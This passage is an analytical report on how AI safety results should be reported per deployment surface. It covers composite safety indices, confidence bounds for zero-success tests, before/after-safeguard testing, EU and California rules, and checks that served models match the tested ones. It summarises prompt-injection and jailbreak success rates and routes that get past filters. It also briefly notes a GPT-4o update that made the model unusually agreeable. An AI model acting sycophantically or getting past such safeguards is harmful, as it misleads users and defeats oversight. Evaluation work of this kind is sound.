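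Accidental harm is different because people in distress don't look for the surface that handles distress worst. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded inappropriately in 40% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm on the API without a system prompt, and in 6% with the claude.ai system prompt. Assuming that 95% of such conversations take place in the app and the rest on the API without a system prompt, the weighted rate is 7.7%. This is a reasonable estimate of how often people receive an inappropriate response, whereas the 40% rate would be about five times too high.

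The weights have to come from each surface's share of conversations about self-harm, which could be very different from its share of all traffic. A surface used heavily by coding agents might handle many requests but very few from people in distress. Anyone responsible for a product built on the API still needs the API figure, however small that product's share of the total.

A weighted score can also include severity. If *w* is a surface's share of use, *r* its failure rate and *h* the average harm of a failure there, expected harm is the sum of *w* × *r* × *h* over the surfaces. Estimating *h* is difficult, but leaving it out assumes that all failures are equally bad. Anthropic checked the successful browsing attacks on Fable 5.1 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, but a success rate would have given them the same weight as attacks that steal passwords.

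### What zero successes can rule out

With an updated set of safeguards, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. A composite score could easily include this as a 0% attack success rate with no further explanation.

Suppose a share *p* of all similar scenarios are vulnerable, meaning that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The chance of testing *n* independent scenarios and finding none vulnerable is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence:

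*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

The test rules out a rate above about 2.3%, or one scenario in 44. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of scenarios run without a success. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such scenarios, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The number of scenarios is a safer basis for the bound than the 1,290 attempts, because ten attacks on the same web page are similar, and if the first nine fail, the tenth probably will too. Dividing by attempts would make the bound look much better, at about 0.2% per attempt.

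Other zeros in Anthropic's tables are weaker evidence. Mythos Preview had no failures in 40 coding scenarios, which rules out only failure rates above 7.2%. Fable 5.1 had none in 110 browsing scenarios with its strongest safeguards, which rules out rates above 2.7%. All of these zeros would look identical in a summary. Published benchmarks often omit such bounds. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

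The bound also applies only to similar attackers. Gray Swan's original coding attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, while the stronger one succeeded in 19.47% on the same scenarios. No calculation from the original test could have predicted the higher rate. The attacks in the September browsing test were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the zero success rate against Fable 5.1 doesn't apply to attackers who adapt to the new model and its safeguards.

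The zero may also describe a configuration that people can't use. In June, Anthropic was still planning to deploy the updated safeguards, and the set then in use allowed 6.5% of attempts. In July, Anthropic tested models in its Cowork product using auto mode, which combines the detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Cowork runs the detectors even when auto mode is off. But the browsing results cover only auto mode and no safeguards, so the table has no result for customers who have auto mode off.

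### Composite scores in use in 2026

The best-known composite, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies rather than individual deployment surfaces. It combines 37 indicators in six areas, including governance, safety frameworks and current harms. In July it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and six other companies lower grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely models perform in production.

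The grades for individual areas sometimes contradict the overall ranking. Meta came fourth with a D+, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which each got a D-. But on current harms, Meta got a D- and the other two each got a C-. A reader worried about harm to today's users could easily draw the wrong conclusion from Meta's higher overall rank.

Other composite scores grade models, such as the Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. The index ranks models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. CAIS runs the tests itself, presumably through APIs. If so, the ranking is weak evidence about chat apps.

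EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an Alignment Index that gives equal weight to four dimensions, based partly on European law. The index has one row per model, so the entry for Gemini 3 Flash doesn't distinguish the API from the Gemini app. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 70 overall, a B, which the index defines as "Good". Its component scores include a 93 and a 49, and an overall score of 49 would count as "Poor".

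*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) has a more detailed set of leaderboards, which separate text from images and ordinary tests from attacks, but don't separate deployment surfaces. It reports these safety scores for text, where higher is better. The means are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Standard tests | Under attack | Many languages | Regulatory rules | Mean |
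|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 54.26 | 77.50 | 90.22 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 41.17 | 67.00 | 73.54 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 33.42 | 64.00 | 77.11 | 63.7 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09 | 31.43 | 51.75 | 64.58 | 57.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 46.39 | 45.97 | 45.97 | 51.2 |

Grok 4.1 Fast has the lowest mean score but the second-highest score under attack. Ma and colleagues mistakenly describe it as last or near-last on every dimension, an error that illustrates their own warning that safety is "not a single scalar metric". All five models now have newer successors, so the table is more useful as an example than as a guide to current products.

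Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark is more specific about surfaces, since it covers coding, computer use and other tool use. But in the September results, Gray Swan hadn't tested one competitor, Qwen 3.8, on computer use, so Qwen 3.8's overall score comes from a different and possibly easier set of tests. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures were in computer use, and leaving out that surface would have lowered its overall score from 1.0% to at most 0.3%.

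The test conditions also differed between companies. Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through public endpoints, which may have such safeguards. Any resulting bias probably works against Claude, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead. Attacks on the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts.

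Scores from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. In between, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic started requiring tests with its fallback models switched on.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks four models by how much money it takes to reliably get past their safeguards against chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Cost is a sensible basis for combining surfaces, because an attacker would take the cheapest route. Such a leaderboard could report the lowest cost across every surface the public can reach, although for a downloadable model that cost would probably be close to zero.

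### The case for a single figure

Developers' own documents are very hard to compare. As Ulurmak and Kurban point out, organisations use different protocols, attempt budgets and judges, so two system cards can each contain hundreds of results with hardly any in common. CAIS runs the same tests on every model, so although an average of those results loses detail, a reader can still tell which model did better on the same questions. If one model leads on every component, as GPT-5.2 did for text, the average still shows which model came first.

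A buyer also has to make one decision, so someone who reads ten separate results will combine them anyway, probably by giving most weight to the last one they read. Unlike a general impression, a published formula can be criticized. eWeek considers the Future of Life Institute's index more useful for assessing a vendor's governance than for ranking products, and purchasing departments do need to assess vendors.

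A grade may be the only result the public hears about, since few newspapers would print a table of prompt-injection rates with the safeguards on and off. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+ and that xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A reader with no technical background can understand both facts and ask the companies about them.

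A fixed formula also makes it harder for a developer to highlight only its best results. In the executive summary of the June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between two other models on coding and computer use, and that it had the best result yet on an outside benchmark. The summary left out browsing, where Mythos 5 was the worst of the three with the deployed safeguards. The browsing table is on page 97 of the card, but a composite score agreed in advance would have had to include the browsing results.

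This last argument is the most persuasive, though it supports any summary that the developer can't adjust afterwards. The highest rate needs no weights and would have exposed the browsing problem better than a mean. But a developer can lower its highest rate by hiring weaker attackers, and a developer that hires excellent ones will look worse than its competitors. Means have the same flaw to a lesser degree.

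The comparison argument depends on every model taking the same tests on the same surfaces, which the Qwen 3.8 example shows isn't guaranteed. There is also no agreed way to weight the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that improving one area of responsible AI can worsen another, and that no framework exists for handling those trade-offs. For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban would keep capability, resistance to misuse and governance disclosure separate.

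Buyers differ too much for one set of weights to suit them all. For example, a vetted partner in June might be choosing between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 for coding and browsing only. With the safeguards on, and ignoring the differences between the attackers, the two models have equal weighted rates when browsing makes up about 22% of the work. Mythos 5 is safer below that share, and Opus 4.8 is safer above it. The partner can calculate this from the separate rates, but not from the plain means of 2.5% and 2.6%.

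## Deciding what a system card should report for each surface

Buyers can weight results to suit their own use only if the developer publishes them separately and explains what each one covers. The simplest way to do this is a table with one row per surface. Each table should cover one kind of harm, with the same test cases and the same judge in every row. A row needs:

- the snapshot;
- the controls that callers have, and whether the testers used them;
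- the safeguards that were on, including any system prompt;
- the attacker's budget in attempts, hours and money;
- the result as a count and a rate, with an interval;
- the reason, if nobody ran the test.

The table below applies this to the weights that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share, using Anthropic's figures from June 2026. The table does not follow the rule about using the same test cases, because the election prompts covered only the first two rows and a separate set of malicious coding requests covered the fourth. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published figures.

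| Surface | Snapshot | Caller's controls | Safeguards on | Attacker's budget | Harmful results | Why not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Fable 5, final version | User's turns | Classifiers, claude.ai prompt | 300 election prompts | 0 of 300 (below 1.0%) | |
| Developer API | Fable 5, final version | System prompt (left empty), earlier turns, tools | Classifiers | 300 election prompts | 2 of 300, or 0.67% (0.1% to 2.4%) | |
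| Coding agent, public | Fable 5 | User's turns, tools | Classifiers, switch to Opus 4.8 | | | Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to keep the filters' effects out |
| Coding agent, vetted | Mythos 5 | User's turns, tools | No additional safeguards | 61 malicious requests, 10 attempts each | 9.75% of attempts (about 4% to 20%) | |
| API with prefill | Fable 5 | First words of the answer | | | Not possible | The API rejects these requests |
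| Raw completion | | All the text | | | | |
| Fine-tuning API | | Training data | | | Not possible | No provider lists the model |
| Cloud host | | | | | | |
| Downloaded weights | | Everything | | | Not possible | Anthropic hasn't published them |

There seem to be no public figures for the blank cells. The most important blank is the one for the public coding agent, because the same weights helped with almost a tenth of malicious requests when Anthropic tested them without additional safeguards. Fable 5's filters may stop most of those requests, but a customer can't tell that from the election results.

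The interval for the vetted agent is wide because it treats the 61 requests, not the 610 attempts, as the sample.

Developers should also label why a cell is empty, so that readers can tell whether an attack is impossible or just untested. "Not possible" means callers don't have the control, as with the dash xAI used for system-message attacks in the Grok 4 apps. "Not tested" means an attack might work. "Withheld" means the developer has a result but hasn't published it. "Covered by another row" means a test on a surface with more controls already limits the result.

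### What to put at the top

Most people won't read all nine rows of the table, so a card also needs a headline result. For deliberate misuse, this should be the result for the weakest surface that the public can reach, followed by the full table.

The headline also has to include public surfaces that nobody tested. In the table above, the developer API is the weakest public surface tested, at 0.67%. Publishing only that figure would reward Anthropic for not testing the public coding agent. A fair headline would be "0.67% on the weakest public surface tested; no result for the coding agent".

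The headline should also include the attacker's budget. For accidental harm, such as poor answers to people in distress, the headline should instead be a rate weighted by use.

### FAR.AI's case for before and after

Another option is to report results before and after safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI argued for this in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Their "pre-mitigation" model has no safety measures and refuses nothing, so tests on it estimate the harm someone could do after getting past every protection. Tests on the "post-mitigation" model, which has safety training, filters or both, measure how well those safeguards work.

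They argue that neither result is enough to decide how to release a model:

| Dangerous capability before safeguards | Refusals after safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Strong | Probably safe on an API or as open weights |
| Not found | Weak | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before more capable models arrive |
| Found | Strong | May be safe on a restricted API; no open weights, and fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards |
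| Found | Weak | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The third row shows why the pair helps compare surfaces. Strong refusals may justify offering a dangerous model on an API, but they don't justify publishing its weights.

The researchers demonstrated the idea on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The questions are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them, so the scores were a rough lower bound on what the models knew. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%.

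For the "after" result, GPT-4o rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, and a classifier flagged 39 of them as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

The researchers then applied two limits, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, so it needed stronger safeguards. o1 exceeded only the knowledge limit, so a guarded API might be acceptable, but its weights had to stay secure. The other two models were below both limits and might have been safe to release even as open weights. When the researchers raised the knowledge limit to 80%, all four models were potentially suitable for release, though GPT-4o still needed better refusals before its successors became more capable.

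*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025), a shorter version, calls the limits arbitrary and the exercise a proof of concept. The numbers are too imprecise to support more than that. Five compliant answers out of 39 would be 13%, with an interval of about 4% to 27%, so a model with that result could have a true rate above or below the 20% limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which reaches the 60% limit. The compliance test also used direct requests, not attacks.

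The case for reporting results both with and without safeguards doesn't depend on those numbers. In early 2025, OpenAI's card for o1 had both, but Anthropic reported only dangerous capabilities on a "low-refusal" model, and Google reported on Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta summarised its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. Some companies have since improved their reporting. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers cyber capability with the safeguards off and attacks with them on.

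Bowen and colleagues argue for running both refusal and capability tests, even when a good result on one seems to make the other unnecessary. Refusal tests on a model that can't help make a weapon show whether the safeguards will be ready for a model that can. Capability tests on a model that always refuses prepare the developer for the day its safeguards fail. The second argument is stronger, because a new model needs its own refusal tests anyway, while a capability result is useful as soon as someone finds a jailbreak.

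Making a version that never refuses also creates a target for theft, so Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security and limited access. Anthropic and OpenAI already make such versions for their own tests, so publishing the results wouldn't add much to that risk.

### What a before-and-after pair misses

The same model can have several different "after safeguards" results. Fable 5 handled long conversations about self-harm far better with the claude.ai prompt than on the API without it. Both are results after safeguards, so a developer who reports only one in the system card could choose the better one without saying anything false.

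"Before safeguards" is ambiguous too. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused almost all advanced cyber requests after OpenAI removed its filters, so that result describes a model with its refusals still in place. The GPT-5.6-Cyber result doesn't show the original model before safeguards either, because the further training also improved the model's skills.

A product protected by trained refusals, a system prompt and a filter has eight combinations of these safeguards, each on or off. A before-and-after pair of tests covers only all off and all on, but many callers face one of the other six. An API customer can replace the app's system prompt but still faces the refusals and the filter. Someone who fine-tunes a hosted model may remove the refusals but still face the filter. Bowen and colleagues recognise part of this problem and ask for a third set of tests, on jailbreaks, fine-tuning and access to the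 weights, which makes their full proposal much closer to a table of surfaces than its title suggests.

The "before" result may not be the worst case. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model never to refuse may make it less capable. A developer should therefore run capability tests on both versions and report the higher score.

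A system card should keep the headline for the weakest public surface and add a table row for the model without safeguards. That row should specify which safeguards the testers removed and who, if anyone, can use the model in that state.

### Keeping the cost down

A full table could require dozens of tests, but developers can skip some of them by first testing the surface that gives callers the most control. If the rate there is low, the ordering rule implies that it is also low on surfaces that have the same filters but give callers fewer controls.

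Suppose a developer will accept an attack success rate of 1%, and its testers attack a fine-tuned model in 300 cases without success. This result rules out a success rate above about 1% for attacks of that strength. The rows for the plain API and the app can then read "covered by the fine-tuning row". The testers should still try any attack known to work well on those surfaces, in case the fine-tuning tests missed something.

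If an attack on the fine-tuned model succeeds in 70% of cases, as one did on GPT-4.1, the developer can't infer results for the other surfaces and has to test them separately. With four surfaces that cost the same to test and a 30% chance that the first passes, a developer that tests the other three only if the first fails runs an average of 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 tests instead of four.

This reduces testing only modestly, and only for attacks. The developer still has to test for accidental harm on each surface that distressed users reach.

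Writing up the results takes much less work than producing them. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers for their own reporting standard and found that many items needed only a few sentences. Most entries in a surface table are facts the testers needed to know before they could start.

### When publication could help attackers

Developers should decide separately whether to publish an attack's success rate and its method. Publishing a 70% success rate for a fine-tuning service helps criminals choose where to spend their money, but it also shows customers that they need another filter, and it doesn't reveal the attack.

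When developers need to redact part of a system card, it is usually the method. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out hazardous details if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is better than an unexplained gap because someone without a stake in the product has seen the evidence.

Delaying publication of a result makes sense when the developer can fix the problem. If testers find a way past a filter in March and the developer fixes it in April, publishing in April loses very little. The delay needs a limit, or a developer could withhold an embarrassing result indefinitely. When outside evaluators test a model already on the market, the EU's code of practice lets the developer block publication of their findings for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally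 necessary. Developers could apply the same limit to their own results.

Delaying doesn't work for open-weight models, so the developer has to use the checks for those models to decide, before release, what to do about the result.

For results that would be dangerous to publish even without the method, Bowen and colleagues suggest giving the full evidence to a government institute, which would write a public summary. They would also accept a public statement of whether the model crossed a fixed threshold. Such a statement would protect the details, but readers couldn't tell whether a surface reported as "below the threshold" passed barely or easily. The card should at least mark the cell "withheld" and identify who has seen the number.

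### Noise and selective quotation

A table with many cells is likely to contain some differences due to chance. A system card that covers eight surfaces and three kinds of harm has 24 results to compare with the previous model's. If each comparison uses the usual 5% significance level, the tests are independent, and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

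A headline rate taken from the worst row has a similar problem. If all eight surfaces have a true rate of 2% and each gets 300 test cases, the highest measured rate will average about 3.2%. The developer would look worse just for testing more surfaces. To avoid this, the developer can use the first round to find the weakest surface, then run the same kind of attack there on new test cases and report the second result as the headline rate.

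Intervals also help readers avoid overinterpreting small gaps. Fable 5 had two election failures on the API and none in the app, but the true failure rates could be identical, so these figures alone don't justify advertising the app as safer.

A company can still quote only its best cell in an advertisement, just as Anthropic left the poor browsing results out of its June summary. Selective quotation is harder if the company chooses the rule for picking its headline result before testing. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance, so that a developer can't stop as soon as the numbers look good.

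### Dating each result

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators state in advance what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a change in the system's components. In a table of results by surface, each row should therefore include a test date and the conditions under which the result stops being valid. The chat app's row might read "June 2026; no longer valid if the claude.ai prompt or the classifiers change". Re-testing after an update is a separate task, but readers should be able to tell from the table when it is due.

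### What rules and standards ask for

The European and Californian rules don't require safety results for each surface, and neither do the two voluntary standards discussed below, though the EU's code comes closest to requiring them.

Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers list every channel through which they distribute a model in the EU and the level of access each gives, such as black-box access or access to the weights. The list would fill the first column of a surface table and part of the third. But it contains no safety results, and the EU's AI Office and national authorities see it only if the AI Office requests it.

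The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's code applies to the most advanced models and asks for much more. Before release, a developer sends the AI Office a report that includes:

- the versions of the model on the market, and how their safeguards and risks differ;
- the system prompt;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
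- all relevant evaluation results, with comparisons across versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The evaluations have to match the skills of likely attackers and the tools the model will have when deployed. The chapter treats copies of a model with different tools or safeguards as different versions, so an app and an API with different filters could count as two versions. A developer could still describe how they differ without measuring an attack success rate on each.

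The public may see much less than the full report contains. Developers publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary can describe the results in general terms. Developers must update the full report when changes in a model's abilities, tools or uses undermine their case for releasing it. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change.

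The code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In July 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gave August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission would begin enforcing the underlying rules.

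California's SB 53 is binding and gives the public more information, but its requirements are less detailed. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can serve as the required report. Developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they generally have to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

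California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company might violate that rule if it presented a result from its app as proof that the model was safe on every surface. But the section doesn't require the company to test the other surfaces.

New York's RAISE Act also covers large developers. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required them to publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It did not require them to report results separately for each surface. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments, so developers should check the amended text.

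The two voluntary standards are more useful to someone designing a table. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. Developers have to report the exact version they tested, which safeguards were on and how much effort they put into getting past them. They also have to give the uncertainty and the number of runs, and report any tests under other conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. If they ran no such tests, they can get full credit by explaining why. STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a dangerous model with a thorough report can score well.

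Audit Cards covers a wider range of evaluations and includes the evaluators' access among the items to report, including whether the safeguards were on. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on this item, giving 2 for thorough information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. Seven reports got a 1 and thirteen got a 0, for an average of 0.35. If a report omits what access the evaluators had, readers can't tell which surface its results describe.

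Published comparisons of developers don't separate deployment surfaces. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies disclosed about their safety tests, but it organised its table by type of risk, such as biology or cybersecurity. The table does record that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final safety tests on the version they released, which helps fill in the snapshot column.

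Developers can report safety results by surface before new rules require it. A company that has signed the EU code already collects most of the entries for a surface table. It could send the complete table to the AI Office and publish a copy with "withheld" in any cell that would be dangerous to disclose.

### Questions for judging a finished card

1. Does the card list every route to the model, including cloud hosts, coding agents and old endpoints that still work?
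2. Which snapshot, system prompt and safeguards does each result describe?
3. Did the testers use all the controls that a real caller on that surface has?
4. Who carried out the attacks, and how many attempts, hours and dollars did they have?
5. Does each result come with a count and an interval?
6. Is there a result without safeguards, and is it clear which ones the testers removed?
7. Does every empty cell have a reason?
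8. Does the headline describe the weakest public surface, and does it mention any that nobody tested?
9. When did the developer run each test, and what change would make the result out of date?

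## Showing that the published results apply to the system being served

A system card can answer all nine questions and still describe a system that customers no longer reach. Developers change prompts, filters and routing after release, and other companies host the same models with their own settings. Before relying on a published result, a reader has to establish that:

- the card names the exact snapshot the developer tested;
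- the service reports which snapshot answered a request;
- the system prompt, filters and settings match those in the test.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define when a model's name is stable enough to link published results to the system being served. The name must refer to the same configuration, including weights, prompts, filters, sampling settings and hardware, at every time and place, and for every account, where someone intends to rely on the results. A name that is stable enough for an afternoon's experiment may therefore not be stable enough for a year-long contract.

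Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider doesn't both disclose and link to a named version and date. A new filter counts even if the weights stay the same. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the model became unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the change within four days, but it called the model GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

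### What nine developers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a study of seven third-party hosts and nine companies that serve their own models through an API.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publish safety figures | 7 of 9 |
| List which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, partly |
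| Let an outsider trace an API answer to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Tie the usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| State which snapshot the chat app serves | 0 of 7 with an app |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers request snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results, so customers can't tell from the card alone whether the results apply to the snapshot they use.

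Anthropic partly identifies the model versions it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so they don't all describe the released model.

The scorecard has 29 questions worth up to 37 points. A single rater answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source, a date and a quotation for each score. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. OpenAI got the most points, 23 of 37, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because the questions about chat apps didn't apply to it. Differences this small aren't a good reason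 to choose one provider over another.

The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples, but the zero for tracing an answer depends on a strict standard. A customer who requests Claude Opus 4.7 by its fixed name can easily find the matching card, but can't confirm that the weights, prompt and filters behind the name are the ones Anthropic tested. The study measures what outsiders can check, and provides no evidence that any company serves a different model from the one it evaluated.

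*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also found that none of the 13 providers it examined, seven developers and six hosts, had public documents fully connecting the published results to the system being served. The researchers also ran four small tests of live services. They found that safety behaviour could vary between hosts of DeepSeek V3, between languages on a single service, and over 30 days of repeated identical requests. The fourth test covered answers that redirect the user to something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss.

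The researchers couldn't trace these differences to a cause. Two hosts of DeepSeek V3 might use different weights, precision, system prompts or filters, and any of these could change the answers in the same way. To find the cause, a tester would have to change one at a time, which only the host can do.

### How one model name can mean several systems

Content filters are the simplest case. Microsoft's Azure service adds them to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API doesn't. According to Microsoft's *default safety policies*, the filters check both prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and block anything above a medium severity threshold. Another filter looks for jailbreaks in the prompt. Customers can change all of these settings, so a refusal rate measured on Azure should be reported with the filter settings used. Hosts also differ in the controls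 they offer, and some accept prefill when the developer's own API doesn't.

Numerical precision also varies. Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b at about 4 bits per weight, while Groq doesn't state the precision it uses for the same model. OpenAI prepared gpt-oss for that 4-bit format, so Together AI's copy is probably a fair match for the tested model. Most models aren't prepared this way. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) rejected one of six cases that used a common 4-bit format, and warns that a copy can pass quality checks and still need its own safety tests.

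The direction of the effect varies between models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tested small models on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B refused 5.7 percentage points more of them and Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer. A customer who knows that a host uses 4-bit weights therefore knows to run a test, but can't adjust the published figure.

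An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a move to a newer version on November 24 and says that regular updates will follow. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page lists no dated version that a customer could request instead. The alias is useful for sampling recent ChatGPT behaviour, but the app has its own prompt and tools and may serve other models. In the McGill audit, ChatGPT's app mostly used a smaller model than the one tested on the API.

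A fixed model ID solves only part of this problem. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID never change, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. Updated safeguards greatly changed Mythos 5's results in Anthropic's own browsing tests, and such an update would leave the model ID the same. Anthropic describes the differences these changes cause as occasional and minor, which may be true of ordinary answers but is too reassuring for safety results.

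Retirement dates differ as well. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for another 11 months. During those months, customers were using a model that outsiders could no longer test on the developer's API.

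The largest reported gap comes from a June 2026 forum post, *the name is not the model*. Its author sent 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through the gateway OpenRouter and, at the same time, through Google's own API. A panel of eleven models judged 57% of the answers through OpenRouter harmful, compared with 12% of those through Google's API. Nearly all the difference was in requests about subjects such as fraud and hacking. Almost all the requests about explosives and other means of causing mass harm were refused on both routes.

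The author then fixed the route within OpenRouter. By a cruder measure, two routes that reported the same dated version complied with 27% and 2% of the requests. Two runs on one route gave about 19% each, so the test itself wasn't creating the gap. This shows that such a gap can occur, but it doesn't establish how often one does, because one person studied one model through one gateway and relied on OpenRouter's labels for the routes.

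### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Most hosts probably do serve the model they advertise. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, describes a cheap way to check, which relies on models having habits. Asked to name a smell in one word, one model will keep choosing "petrichor" where most choose "lavender". Parikh recorded the answers of 94 models to 96 such questions, then scored each candidate model against the answers from an unknown service by adding up

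log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)].

*n* is the number of times the candidate previously gave that answer, *N* is the number of its recorded answers to the question, and *V* is the number of different answers across all models, plus one. Suppose *N* is 8 and *V* is 20. A candidate that gave the answer six times scores log 0.61, and one that never gave it scores log 0.01, so this single answer favors the first candidate by a factor of 61. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

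Parikh spent $7.20 applying this to 96 services on OpenRouter that together offered 13 open models. The answers matched the advertised model on 92 services. One of the other four was probably running with reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained. The last was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers identified it as Gemma 4, and it charged for exactly the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. The host insisted it was serving Meta's official release. The service later disappeared from OpenRouter.

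A service that runs the right model may still have the wrong setup. Of the 96 services, 22 gave answers that differed measurably from those of other hosts of the same model, and 18 of these 22 still matched the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026), another method for detecting substituted models, allows for such differences because honest hosts don't all run a model in the same way.

Bills can also reveal hidden text. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, so someone had added about 1,200 tokens in front of it. This could be a safety prompt like the one xAI described for Grok 4 Fast, but Parikh couldn't see the text, and OpenRouter might have added it. A Grok customer could learn more by repeating the question with their own system prompt. When Parikh did this on a service offering Kimi K2.5, the number of extra tokens fell from 19 to 1, which suggests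 that the customer's prompt had replaced the default one. The xAI cards don't specify whether this happens on Grok. The check can miss hidden text, because five models gave the current date although their bills showed no extra tokens.

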